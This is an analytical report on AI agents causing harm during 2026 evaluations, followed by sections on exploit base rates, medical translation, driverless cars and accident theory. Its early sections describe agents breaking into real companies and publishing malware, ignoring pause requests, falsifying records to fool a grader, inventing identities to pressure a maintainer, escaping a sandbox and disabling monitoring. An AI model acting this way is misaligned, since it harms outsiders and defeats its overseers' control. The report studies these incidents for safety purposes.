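Hugging Face's investigators had thought the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions. One of them, Adrien Carreira, said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR is more likely to be right about the motive because it could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer their aims mostly from what they did on its servers. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test and had no interest in harming the company.

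The agents also organised themselves. One of them sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board during the periods when it was active, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing but would give the others information. Agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

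A few agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. But METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them soon joined. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the attackers made up no more than 3.5% of all the agents launched, mostly because few agents found the board. METR studied only agents that took part in the board, so it may have missed some that looked at it and left, in which case 90% is too high.

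Agents put a lot of work into falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found that they had falsified at least 96 records, about 7%, though only in small trials. In every case METR saw, the agent's reasoning was about deceiving the automated grader, not the people running the test. The falsification was therefore more an elaborate form of reward hacking than a plot against OpenAI, but a false record can mislead a human investigator just as well.

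METR described the limits of its investigation at length. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed a list of seven questions with METR, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, and it limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text noted it. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, because they needed AI agents to read so much material. They said these agents were often unreliable. They could not question the model mainly responsible for the behaviour. Their findings are strong evidence of what the agents did and wrote during one week in July, but weaker evidence of how the same model would behave elsewhere.

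### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic started the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents across six runs. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

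The runs took place in test environments belonging to an outside company, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments were connected to the internet, and Claude did not have to bypass any barrier to reach it.

In one test, Irregular invented a target company whose name matched a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the invented company properly, found the real website and broke into it. It did this in four runs, taking credentials and gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three incidents.

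Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems, although it had not known the company existed when it published the package.

An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped later in the run, after concluding that the target was real.

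Meta and Google have also disclosed test breaches that began with configuration errors.

### AISI's live-internet runs

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on one of two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions. No barrier had failed, because AISI had given the agents internet access. It did so to let them download tools, and because a human attacker would have access too. It also had the developers' filters switched off, as evaluators commonly do.

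Most of these cases were part of one sustained effort by Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. The agent also left messages inviting other agents to cooperate, and agents in later runs found and used accounts it had left behind.

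On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour. General monitoring had happened to catch this unusual traffic, and nobody was watching the test itself as it ran. An agent using an ordinary connection might have carried on for longer. AISI found that no harm had resulted, but admitted that in several cases only an alert human had prevented harm.

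AISI gave several explanations, including the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task, and a faulty prompt that in some runs led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also targeted outsiders in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation. AISI had not instructed the agents to avoid deceiving real people, because it thought this unnecessary with models trained to behave well.

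### Infrastructure errors or model failures

Anthropic described its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software and set-up around a model. That reasonably describes how the incidents began. Claude had been told to break into something and given false information about where it was. Test networks often contain realistic details, so a real company's website would not immediately look out of place.

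Two things have to happen, however, before a test harms an outsider:

P(harm) = P(open path) × P(agent uses it harmfully, given an open path).

Anthropic and Irregular were responsible for the open path. The agent's use of it depended on the model as well as the instructions, and not all models acted the same way.

Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning in all four of its runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 recognised at first that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet was real, and called this "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the scene was staged. It also tried to get money to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account. Anthropic concedes that a human participant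 would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just a test, and that Claude's behaviour fell short regardless of what it believed. The false instructions excuse much of what the models did at first, but they excuse little of what Opus 4.7 did after it recognised a real company.

Anthropic noted that its newest model was the one that stopped, but rightly warned against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. The newest model was involved in only one of the six runs, and a model that stops only half the time could easily have produced the same result. It had also broken into the company before it stopped.

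The rate in the runs that Anthropic reviewed was low, at 6 in 141,006 (about one in 23,500), but it depends on both how often the connection was live and how often Claude then misused it. Anthropic did not say how many of the runs had a live connection, so outsiders cannot work out how often Claude misused a connection when it had one.

AISI's runs come closer to measuring that, because the connection was open in every run. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8%. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. These rates apply to a difficult attack task with the filters off, and they include failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. The runs also influenced one another through the accounts that agents left behind, so the nine Mythos 5 runs are weaker evidence than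 nine independent ones. Even so, the open connection does not easily explain the gap between the models, since all of them had it.

OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported, meaning that the model's aims were at fault as well as the company's infrastructure. In a training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that complicated cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common over time, and that the training had reinforced the cheating. OpenAI had also given many agents tasks they could not do, and the agents rarely gave up.

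OpenAI adds that it had not applied its usual safeguards to the test. In later experiments, the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less frequent. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident. An alert must also reach somebody who will act on it, and the people who saw the warning signs in May did not stop the agents.

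### Pauses, inquiries and a lawsuit

All three organisations stopped some work. AISI ended the related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations and some training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). OpenAI restricted access to the research model and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models it intended to release. On 26 August it was slowly restarting some research, but its largest planned training run was still on hold.

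OpenAI and AISI also changed how they test. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. If a monitor raises the most severe kind of alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. AISI decided that evaluators must justify internet access each time instead of having it by default, and it published an update on its security changes on 1 October. It has also tested for the same behaviour in a full simulation, which exposed no one. In late September it reported that in this simulation OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both Anthropic and AISI planned to have METR review their incidents.

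American politicians began questioning OpenAI in September. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of the company, and ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) described separate requests for information from other lawmakers. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

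California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued the company on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that this does not mean there were more than 80 successful attacks. OpenAI may have thought the unreported cases too minor to publish, but outsiders cannot judge that while the cases remain private. The gap means that counts of published incidents are likely to fall well short of the true number, as with laboratory accidents.

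Two allegations concern events after OpenAI tightened its security. On 20 September an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. If the alert was of the most severe kind, that was four times as long as OpenAI's new rule allowed. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that, according to Bonta, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. METR had found no agent that effectively disabled monitoring among the 44 incidents it listed in the spring.

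In a statement quoted by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI company had identified. The incidents at Anthropic partly support that reply, but they do not rebut the charge that OpenAI had weeks of warning. No court had ruled on the claims when California filed them. The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant. California is also seeking OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and an order to change its practices, either of which could cost the company far more.

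## How often demonstrations transfer, and how long it takes

People have documented the Hugging Face breach, EternalBlue and the Soviet bomb in detail because each had large consequences. Hardly anyone writes the history of a demonstration that led to nothing. A reader who knows only the famous cases will therefore expect demonstrations to transfer, even if most do not.

A simple model shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that a share b of all demonstrations transfer, that people remember a transferred one with probability r₁, and that they remember any other with probability r₀. Among the cases that people remember, the share that transferred is

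b·r₁ ÷ (b·r₁ + (1 − b)·r₀).

If 4% of demonstrations transfer, and people remember 90% of those but only 1% of the rest, about 79% of the remembered cases will have transferred.

Measured lags are also distorted. A demonstration from January 2025 cannot yet have shown a lag of more than two years, because not enough time has passed. Recent cases, including most of those that involve AI, will therefore look faster than older ones even if nothing has changed. On the other hand, a transfer that nobody detects is recorded as a failure, which makes transfer look rarer than it is.

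### Counting software flaws

Security researchers have the best counts because they can start with the flaws and then look for attacks. The public CVE list numbers each disclosed flaw, and sensors on company networks record attempts to exploit many of these flaws.

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, found recorded attacks within twelve months on 921 (3.7%) of the 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018. The share was 16.5% among the 2,212 flaws with a published proof of concept, and 37.1% among the 283 with working attack code in a ready-made hacking toolkit.

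The 16.5% is the closest of these figures to a base rate because a proof of concept, unlike a bare description of a flaw, is a demonstration. By subtraction, attackers exploited about 2.4% of the flaws that had no published proof of concept. Two later studies allow the same calculation. *Improving vulnerability remediation through better exploit prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2020) covered a longer period, and Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* covered a more recent one.

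| Study | Flaws published | Share exploited | With public code | Without public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues, 2019 | 2016–2018 | 3.7% | 16.5% | 2.4% |
| Jacobs and colleagues, 2020 | 2009–2018 | 5.5% | about 22% | about 3% |
| Kenna Security | 2017–2020 | 3.7% | 20% | 2.6% |

The three studies agree well, but they are not independent. Analysts from one firm, Cyentia, worked on all of them, with data from Kenna and from sensors belonging to the security company Fortinet. Those sensors miss attacks that no detection rule covers. They also count attempts that would have failed, although CISA's definition of exploitation "in the wild" includes those.

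Other estimates of the share of flaws that attackers exploit differ mainly because they cover different lengths of time. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that about 6% of 237,687 flaws had ever been exploited. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, followed flaws published from January 2024 to March 2026 and found that attackers had exploited between 1.4% and 2.4% by late October, depending on the group of companies whose software was affected. The newest of those flaws had been public for only seven months.

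Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, estimated the share of flaws that attackers have exploited from past predictions instead of counting attacks. They got 1.5% for flaws published since March 2023 and 14.6% for all flaws, some of which date from the 1980s. Older flaws have had more time to attract an attacker, but the predictions for them are less accurate, and Mell and Spring do not know the margin of error. The higher figure deserves little weight until somebody checks it against recorded attacks.

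The base rate also depends on what counts as a demonstration. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, collected 470,921 reports from 13 databases and found at least one for 21.1% of flaws, about three times the share for which Kenna had found code. Counting all these reports would probably lower the share of demonstrations that transfer. Many of the reports are also poor demonstrations. Eight participants tried to reproduce 150 flaws from the published instructions and succeeded directly with only 42. They raised that to about 118 by combining sources and using a language model to fill gaps and diagnose errors, so AI may be making incomplete demonstrations more useful.

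Security researchers disagree about how well a proof of concept predicts real attacks. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) cites an earlier conclusion by Allodi and Massacci that publication in Exploit-DB, a large public collection of exploits, is not a good indicator of them. This is compatible with the figures above. A flaw with a proof of concept is about seven times as likely to be attacked, yet roughly five out of six such flaws go unexploited for at least a year. Relying on published code would also miss many attacks, because it existed for only about half of the exploited flaws in the 2020 study and only about a third of those in Kenna's data.

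### Does published code cause attacks?

Attackers and researchers are both drawn to flaws in widely used software such as Windows, so an attack that follows a proof of concept may not have been based on it. A researcher may also publish code because attackers are already using the flaw.

Jacobs and colleagues partly allowed for this in 2019 by including the software's maker and the type of flaw in their model. In the raw data, flaws with a published proof of concept had about eight times the odds of being exploited, where odds are the chance that attackers exploit a flaw divided by the chance that they do not. In their model, the factor falls to about 4.5, partly because they counted ready-made attack code separately, while being in a Microsoft product multiplies the odds by more than 11. The target therefore matters at least as much as the code, and the model cannot account for features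 of a target that the researchers did not measure.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was closer to an experiment. A group of large American companies got the model early through Project Glasswing to look for flaws in their own and open-source software, and they began disclosing far more of them. Mosk found that the number of these companies' flaws with public attack code rose by about two thirds relative to other large non-Chinese companies without access, but the number that attackers exploited did not detectably change. About 6.5 a month were still exploited within three months of disclosure.

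Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding flaws. If so, publishing more code gives them more choice without leading to more attacks in the short run. But his counts are small, so they rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise. If attacks kept pace with code, we would expect them to rise by two thirds, which his counts may not rule out. Anthropic also chose the companies, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result.

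Kenna Security argues that publishing attack code too early causes harm. When the code appeared before a patch, exploitation came an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch came first. Among exploited flaws, those with public code also had nearly 15 times as much recorded attack activity as those without. Early code did not seem to prompt faster repairs, which took organisations an average of 63 days when the code came first and 53 days when the patch did.

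Kenna's analysts also considered whether attacks only seemed to start earlier because published code had helped defenders detect them. They rejected this partly because detection rules arrived later when code preceded the patch. They said they had ruled out every other explanation, but none of the three hypotheses they tested was that especially attractive flaws draw both early code and early attacks. Kenna sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. The evidence that early code speeds up attacks is reasonably good, but 98 days probably overestimates the effect.

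Mitra and Ransbotham (2012), in *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks*, compared software flaws disclosed to everyone at once with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. They found that full disclosure made a first attack more likely and helped attacks spread faster. Ransbotham and Mitra (2016), in *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, add that the attacks also end sooner. Judging full disclosure by its first few weeks alone would therefore overstate the total harm.

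Publishing working code very probably brings some attacks forward and causes others. The sevenfold difference in exploitation rates between flaws with and without published code overstates that effect, because some targets would attract more attacks anyway. Nobody has measured the effect of publication itself well, and researchers can't reasonably publish attack code for randomly chosen flaws.

### What "time to exploit" measures

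Another widely quoted figure is the mean time to exploit, which seems to show attackers getting faster every year. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, put it at 63 days for 2018. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimate of minus 7 days. The time is counted from the day the software's maker releases a patch, so a negative value means that, on average, attackers began using the flaws a week before the patch.

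The mean covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it cannot show how often flaws lead to attacks. It also doesn't measure the time from a demonstration to an attack, because attackers who use a flaw before there is a patch have often discovered it themselves, and their attack may be the first demonstration.

A fall in the mean does not even require anyone to work faster. If attackers reach a share z of the exploited flaws before the patch, by an average of a days, and reach the rest afterwards, by an average of b days, then

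mean time to exploit = (1 − z)·b − z·a.

Suppose that a is 20 days and b is 30. If attackers are early for half of the flaws, the mean is 5 days. If they are early for three quarters, the mean is minus 7.5 days, although both groups attack as quickly as before. The change would still leave defenders worse off, because more attacks would come before they could install a patch.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, therefore report the early and late groups separately. They measured from public disclosure and tried to exclude dates that only showed when a catalogue had added a backlog. Evidence of exploitation appeared a median of 298 days after disclosure for 2,389 flaws, and a median of about four days before disclosure for 69.

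The 298-day figure overstates how long it took for attacks to begin. Of the 3,756 flaws for which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had an exploitation date, 2,401 had only the date on which a catalogue listed the flaw, and somebody must have noticed an attack before then. In their first attempt, about 40% of the supposed exploitation dates were actually publication dates for proofs of concept, because a program had misclassified demonstrations as attacks. After they corrected this, the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

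A chart called the Zero Day Clock shows a much sharper drop. According to *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), its mean delay fell from 2.3 years for flaws published in 2018 to about three hours for those published in 2026. But the data end on 1 July 2026, so the delay for a 2018 flaw could be eight years, while the delay for a 2026 flaw could be six months at most. The chart also measures the time to the first public attack code instead of the first attack. The cut-off alone cannot explain a mean of a few hours, so people have probably become faster at writing exploits, but how much faster is uncertain.

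| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Patch | First exploitation | Mean of −7 days |
| Mosk, Glasswing companies | Publication | First public evidence of exploitation | Median of 0 days |
| Mosk, Chinese companies | Publication | First public evidence of exploitation | Median of 175 days |
| Cyentia | Publication | First observed attack | Half within about 139 days |
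| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, late group | Public disclosure | First evidence of exploitation | Median of 298 days |
| *Certifying Ghosts*, 2026 flaws | Publication | First public attack code | Mean of about 3 hours |

None of these times is measured from a demonstration. Several depend heavily on who is watching for attacks, as Mosk's two rows show. Attackers eventually exploit Chinese products about as often as those of most other companies, but many of the exploited flaws are in home routers and cameras, where observers take longer to record attacks.

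Cyentia found that 38% of current exploitation attempts target flaws published more than ten years ago. Attackers will probably keep ignoring a demonstration they have ignored for a year, but someone may still pick it up much later if the vulnerable machines remain in use.

### Promising findings in medicine

Medicine shows how often laboratory demonstrations fail to transfer even when almost everyone involved is trying to make them succeed. In *Translation of Highly Promising Basic Science Research into Clinical Applications* (2003), Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six leading journals. They found 101 papers whose authors claimed that a laboratory finding had clear promise for treating or preventing disease, and followed each finding until 2002.

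| Stage reached by 2002 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Published as promising | 101 |
| Tested in at least one randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a positive result | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| Used widely for the licensed purpose | 1 |

Most of the findings never reached a randomised trial. A treatment may work in cells or mice but not in people, cause side effects, or be no better than existing ones. Findings with an author from industry moved into clinical testing much faster, so lack of money may have stopped some findings.

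With only one success among 101 findings, the true rate of wide use could be as high as about 5%. Twenty years may also be too short a time to follow the findings. In a later study, *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (2008), Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues traced prominent treatments backwards and found a median of 24 years between the first description of a treatment and its first highly cited clinical study. Because the study included only treatments that had attracted attention, it can show how long transfer takes but not how often it happens. Together, the two studies suggest that a few of the 101 findings may have succeeded after 2002, though probably not enough to make success common.

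The attack code had to meet a much lower standard than the medical findings. A criminal can profit from code that works on one machine in ten, because trying it on the other nine takes little effort. A drug has to help patients reliably without harming many of them, and regulators demand evidence that it does.

### Self-driving cars

Driverless cars also had to become extremely reliable before companies could sell rides in them. DARPA held three contests for driverless vehicles. In March 2004, the best entrant covered about 12 km of a desert course more than 200 km long. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a desert course of similar length. In November 2007, six finished a course of roughly 96 km in a mock town with other traffic.

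The 2007 result looked close to city driving, but DARPA had supplied a map, and there were no pedestrians. The distance was also far too short to show that the cars were safe. Even a perfect run of 96 km is compatible with a serious failure every 32 km on average, by the same rule that applied to the safety record of recombinant DNA. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that cars would have to travel about 440 million km without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill no more often than American drivers do.

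How long transfer took depends on what counts as the first use outside the demonstration. Google began its project in 2009, and in October 2015, eight years after DARPA's last contest, one of its cars carried a blind man alone through Austin, Texas. Its successor, Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, almost 13 years after the contest. In February 2026, more than 18 years after the contest, Waymo said it was providing over 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas.

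Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, reached public roads but did not stay there. California suspended its permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year. Waymo's growth shows that sceptics were wrong to take the long delay as proof of failure, although driverless taxis took longer to arrive after 2007 than the few years some people had expected.

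The engineers spent most of those years on rare events, such as unusual roadworks or a person stepping out from behind a van. A demonstration contains few of these, so it shows little about how a car will handle them. The same difficulty slows any AI system that has to work unsupervised for paying customers.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

By 2025, AI models were outscoring expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of written questions about practical laboratory problems. People worried that the models could help untrained people do dangerous work, but the test didn't measure whether a model could help a beginner carry out the work by hand.

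*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use AI models. Four of those 77 (5.2%) completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet.

The trial found no evidence that AI help made novices more likely to complete the whole sequence, but with nine successes in total it could easily have missed an effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference is from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the AI group. A 6-point advantage would have meant that AI help nearly doubled the completion rate. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as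 they had.

Results for the separate tasks were more favourable to AI, with the AI group succeeding more often in four of the five. In growing cells, for example, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A combined analysis, which the researchers devised after seeing the data, estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit on single steps is therefore quite possible, but it may not have been enough to get a beginner through the whole sequence, because a mistake at any step could ruin the rest.

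The written test was a poor predictor of what novices could achieve, at least with these models. Much laboratory skill is tacit, as in weapons design, and a beginner may not notice what has gone wrong or know what to ask. But the trial took place in the summer of 2025, so it cannot show how much the more capable models released since then would help a novice.

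## What past cases can and cannot show about containment

Security researchers can count how many published flaws attackers go on to use. Nobody has a comparable count for containment, because laboratories report few of their accidents and the famous cases became known because a barrier failed. Accident researchers have two general theories instead. One is that complicated systems will eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw, however many barriers they have. The other is that a well-run organisation can prevent nearly all such failures.

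### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the pessimistic theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) describes two properties of hazardous systems. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects many others, which leaves little time to respond. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that starts from small faults. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the design, and he concluded that nobody should build such a system if an accident would be catastrophic.

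In Perrow's view, extra barriers do not solve the problem, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the reactor core melted.

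Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers replied by studying organisations that did hazardous work for years with few accidents, including American air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. In these organisations, leaders put safety first, staff trained constantly and learned from near-misses, and the people closest to a danger could act without waiting for orders. The researchers thought that good organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties", in the words of the political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019). Later work in this tradition advised managers to look out for weak signals and not to dismiss an odd event as a familiar one. NASA's managers did the opposite in 2003. When foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during its launch, they treated it like earlier debris strikes that had done no serious harm.

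Neither theory fits accident rates well. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft in his most accident-prone category. But no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he rated fairly low, has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by its accident rate, which would make his argument circular.

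The high-reliability researchers chose easier cases than they realised. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors, so one controller's mistake rarely spreads. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather. La Porte and a colleague wrote that the people they studied "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", but the space shuttle's engineers did not have such complete knowledge. The shuttle had just over 4,000 parts whose failure could destroy it, though some had backups, and Dulac and colleagues counted more than 3,000 NASA waivers that let it fly with possible problems unresolved.

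AI developers are in much the same position as the shuttle's engineers, because nobody comes close to knowing everything a new agent will do. The safety record of air traffic control therefore offers little reassurance about AI tests, though the advice about weak signals would have been useful to OpenAI in May 2026.

Leveson and colleagues think both sides paid too little attention to design. They rank backup barriers among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and prefer to remove the hazard or separate the system's parts. Someone evaluating an AI agent can do this by giving it a simulated internet instead of filtering its access to the real one.

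Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, apply both theories to AI and describe an attempt to reconcile them. In this account, staff in a reliable organisation gradually depart from written procedures because shortcuts save time and nothing goes wrong. Their work then no longer fits together when an emergency requires it to. High-reliability theory would describe the organisation before it has drifted far, and Perrow's theory would describe it afterwards. The account fits the slow decline in standards at Pirbright before the foot-and-mouth outbreak, but it is too easy to fit to any record, since one can always claim that an organisation without accidents has not drifted far enough yet.

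### Sagan's study of nuclear weapons

American nuclear forces seemed to strongly support high-reliability theory, because they had handled thousands of weapons for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental war. In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan used formerly classified records to look for near-disasters, especially during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and in a 1968 bomber crash.

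The bomber crashed near Thule in Greenland, where the United States had a radar station to detect Soviet missiles. The air force kept a bomber flying near the station as a backup for the warning system, so that its crew could confirm whether an attack had destroyed the station. But the bomber carried nuclear weapons. If one had exploded near the station, headquarters could have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, as it would have in a real attack.

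Another near-accident began in November 1979, when staff at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, were testing new software with a simulated world war. According to the U.S. Space Force, they planned to use an offline backup system. On 9 November the simulated missiles appeared on the live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him aboard. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was about to telephone Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact fault.

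Harold Brown, the defence secretary, thought the episode showed that the safeguards worked. His report to Carter is included in Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers saw that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches, and they judged the warning false in under six minutes. Brown wrote that a new rule against connecting the test computer without notice had "eliminated" the possibility of a repeat. NORAD issued three more false alerts in May and June 1980. Bomber crews started their engines during the one on 3 June. The Pentagon blamed both June alerts on a failed 46-cent chip. The 1980 alerts had a different cause, so they did not prove Brown's rule ineffective, but he now warned Carter that an unrelated fault might cause another false alert.

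Sagan considered the false alerts normal accidents. He criticised officials for blaming a chip or a wrongly loaded tape when the design of the warning system was at fault, and he thought the same alert during a crisis might have ended worse. Each theory explains part of what happened in 1979. As Perrow would have expected, nobody had foreseen how a test could reach the live display. Trained staff were then able to recognise the error quickly because the satellites and radars did not depend on the faulty software. Their judgement would have helped much less if every screen had shown the same false missiles.

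The near-accidents Sagan describes cannot establish how safe nuclear weapons were. Leveson and colleagues observe that one reader may attribute the harmless outcomes to luck and another to strong defences. If there were 30 near-accidents and all ended harmlessly, the rule applied to the safety record of recombinant DNA shows that this record is compatible with a chance of disaster of almost 10% each time. Sagan thought that the military had done better than anyone should have expected. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which he attributes the remaining problems to "the inherent limits of organizational safety".

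*Limits of safety* (1995), a conference summary, names three limits on safety. Extra safety devices often create hidden faults that defeat several of them at once, failures spread quickly in tightly coupled systems, and people with interests to protect do not learn freely from accidents.

### Three barriers with a shared fault

Simple arithmetic shows how much the hidden faults matter. The numbers here are an illustration and do not describe any real laboratory. Suppose that an experiment has three barriers and that each fails in one trial out of 100, so p = 0.01. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same trial is

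P = p³ = 0.01³ = 1 in 1,000,000.

Now suppose that 5% of each barrier's failures come from a common cause that defeats all three. If β is that share, then

P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³ = 0.0005 + 0.0000009,

or about 1 in 2,000, which is some 500 times worse. Almost all of the risk comes from the first term. As with the escaped seeds, the chance of at least one breach in n trials is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ.

| Barriers | All fail in one trial | At least one breach in 1,000 trials |
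|---|---|---|
| Three, independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Three, 5% of failures shared | About 1 in 2,000 | 39% |
| Four, 5% of failures shared by all | About 1 in 2,000 | 39% |
| Three, 1% of failures shared | About 1 in 9,900 | 10% |

A fourth barrier with the same weakness adds almost no protection here. One that fails just as often but does not share the weakness would reduce the chance of a breach to about 1 in 200,000 per trial. Anyone trying to make an experiment safer should therefore ask what could defeat all the existing barriers together before adding another of the same kind.

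The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in one of its booster rockets. The joint had a backup seal, but the first seal's failure led to the backup failing too. Leveson and colleagues add that the backup had made managers more willing to launch in cold weather. The simple formula leaves out the effect a barrier has on how much risk people take.

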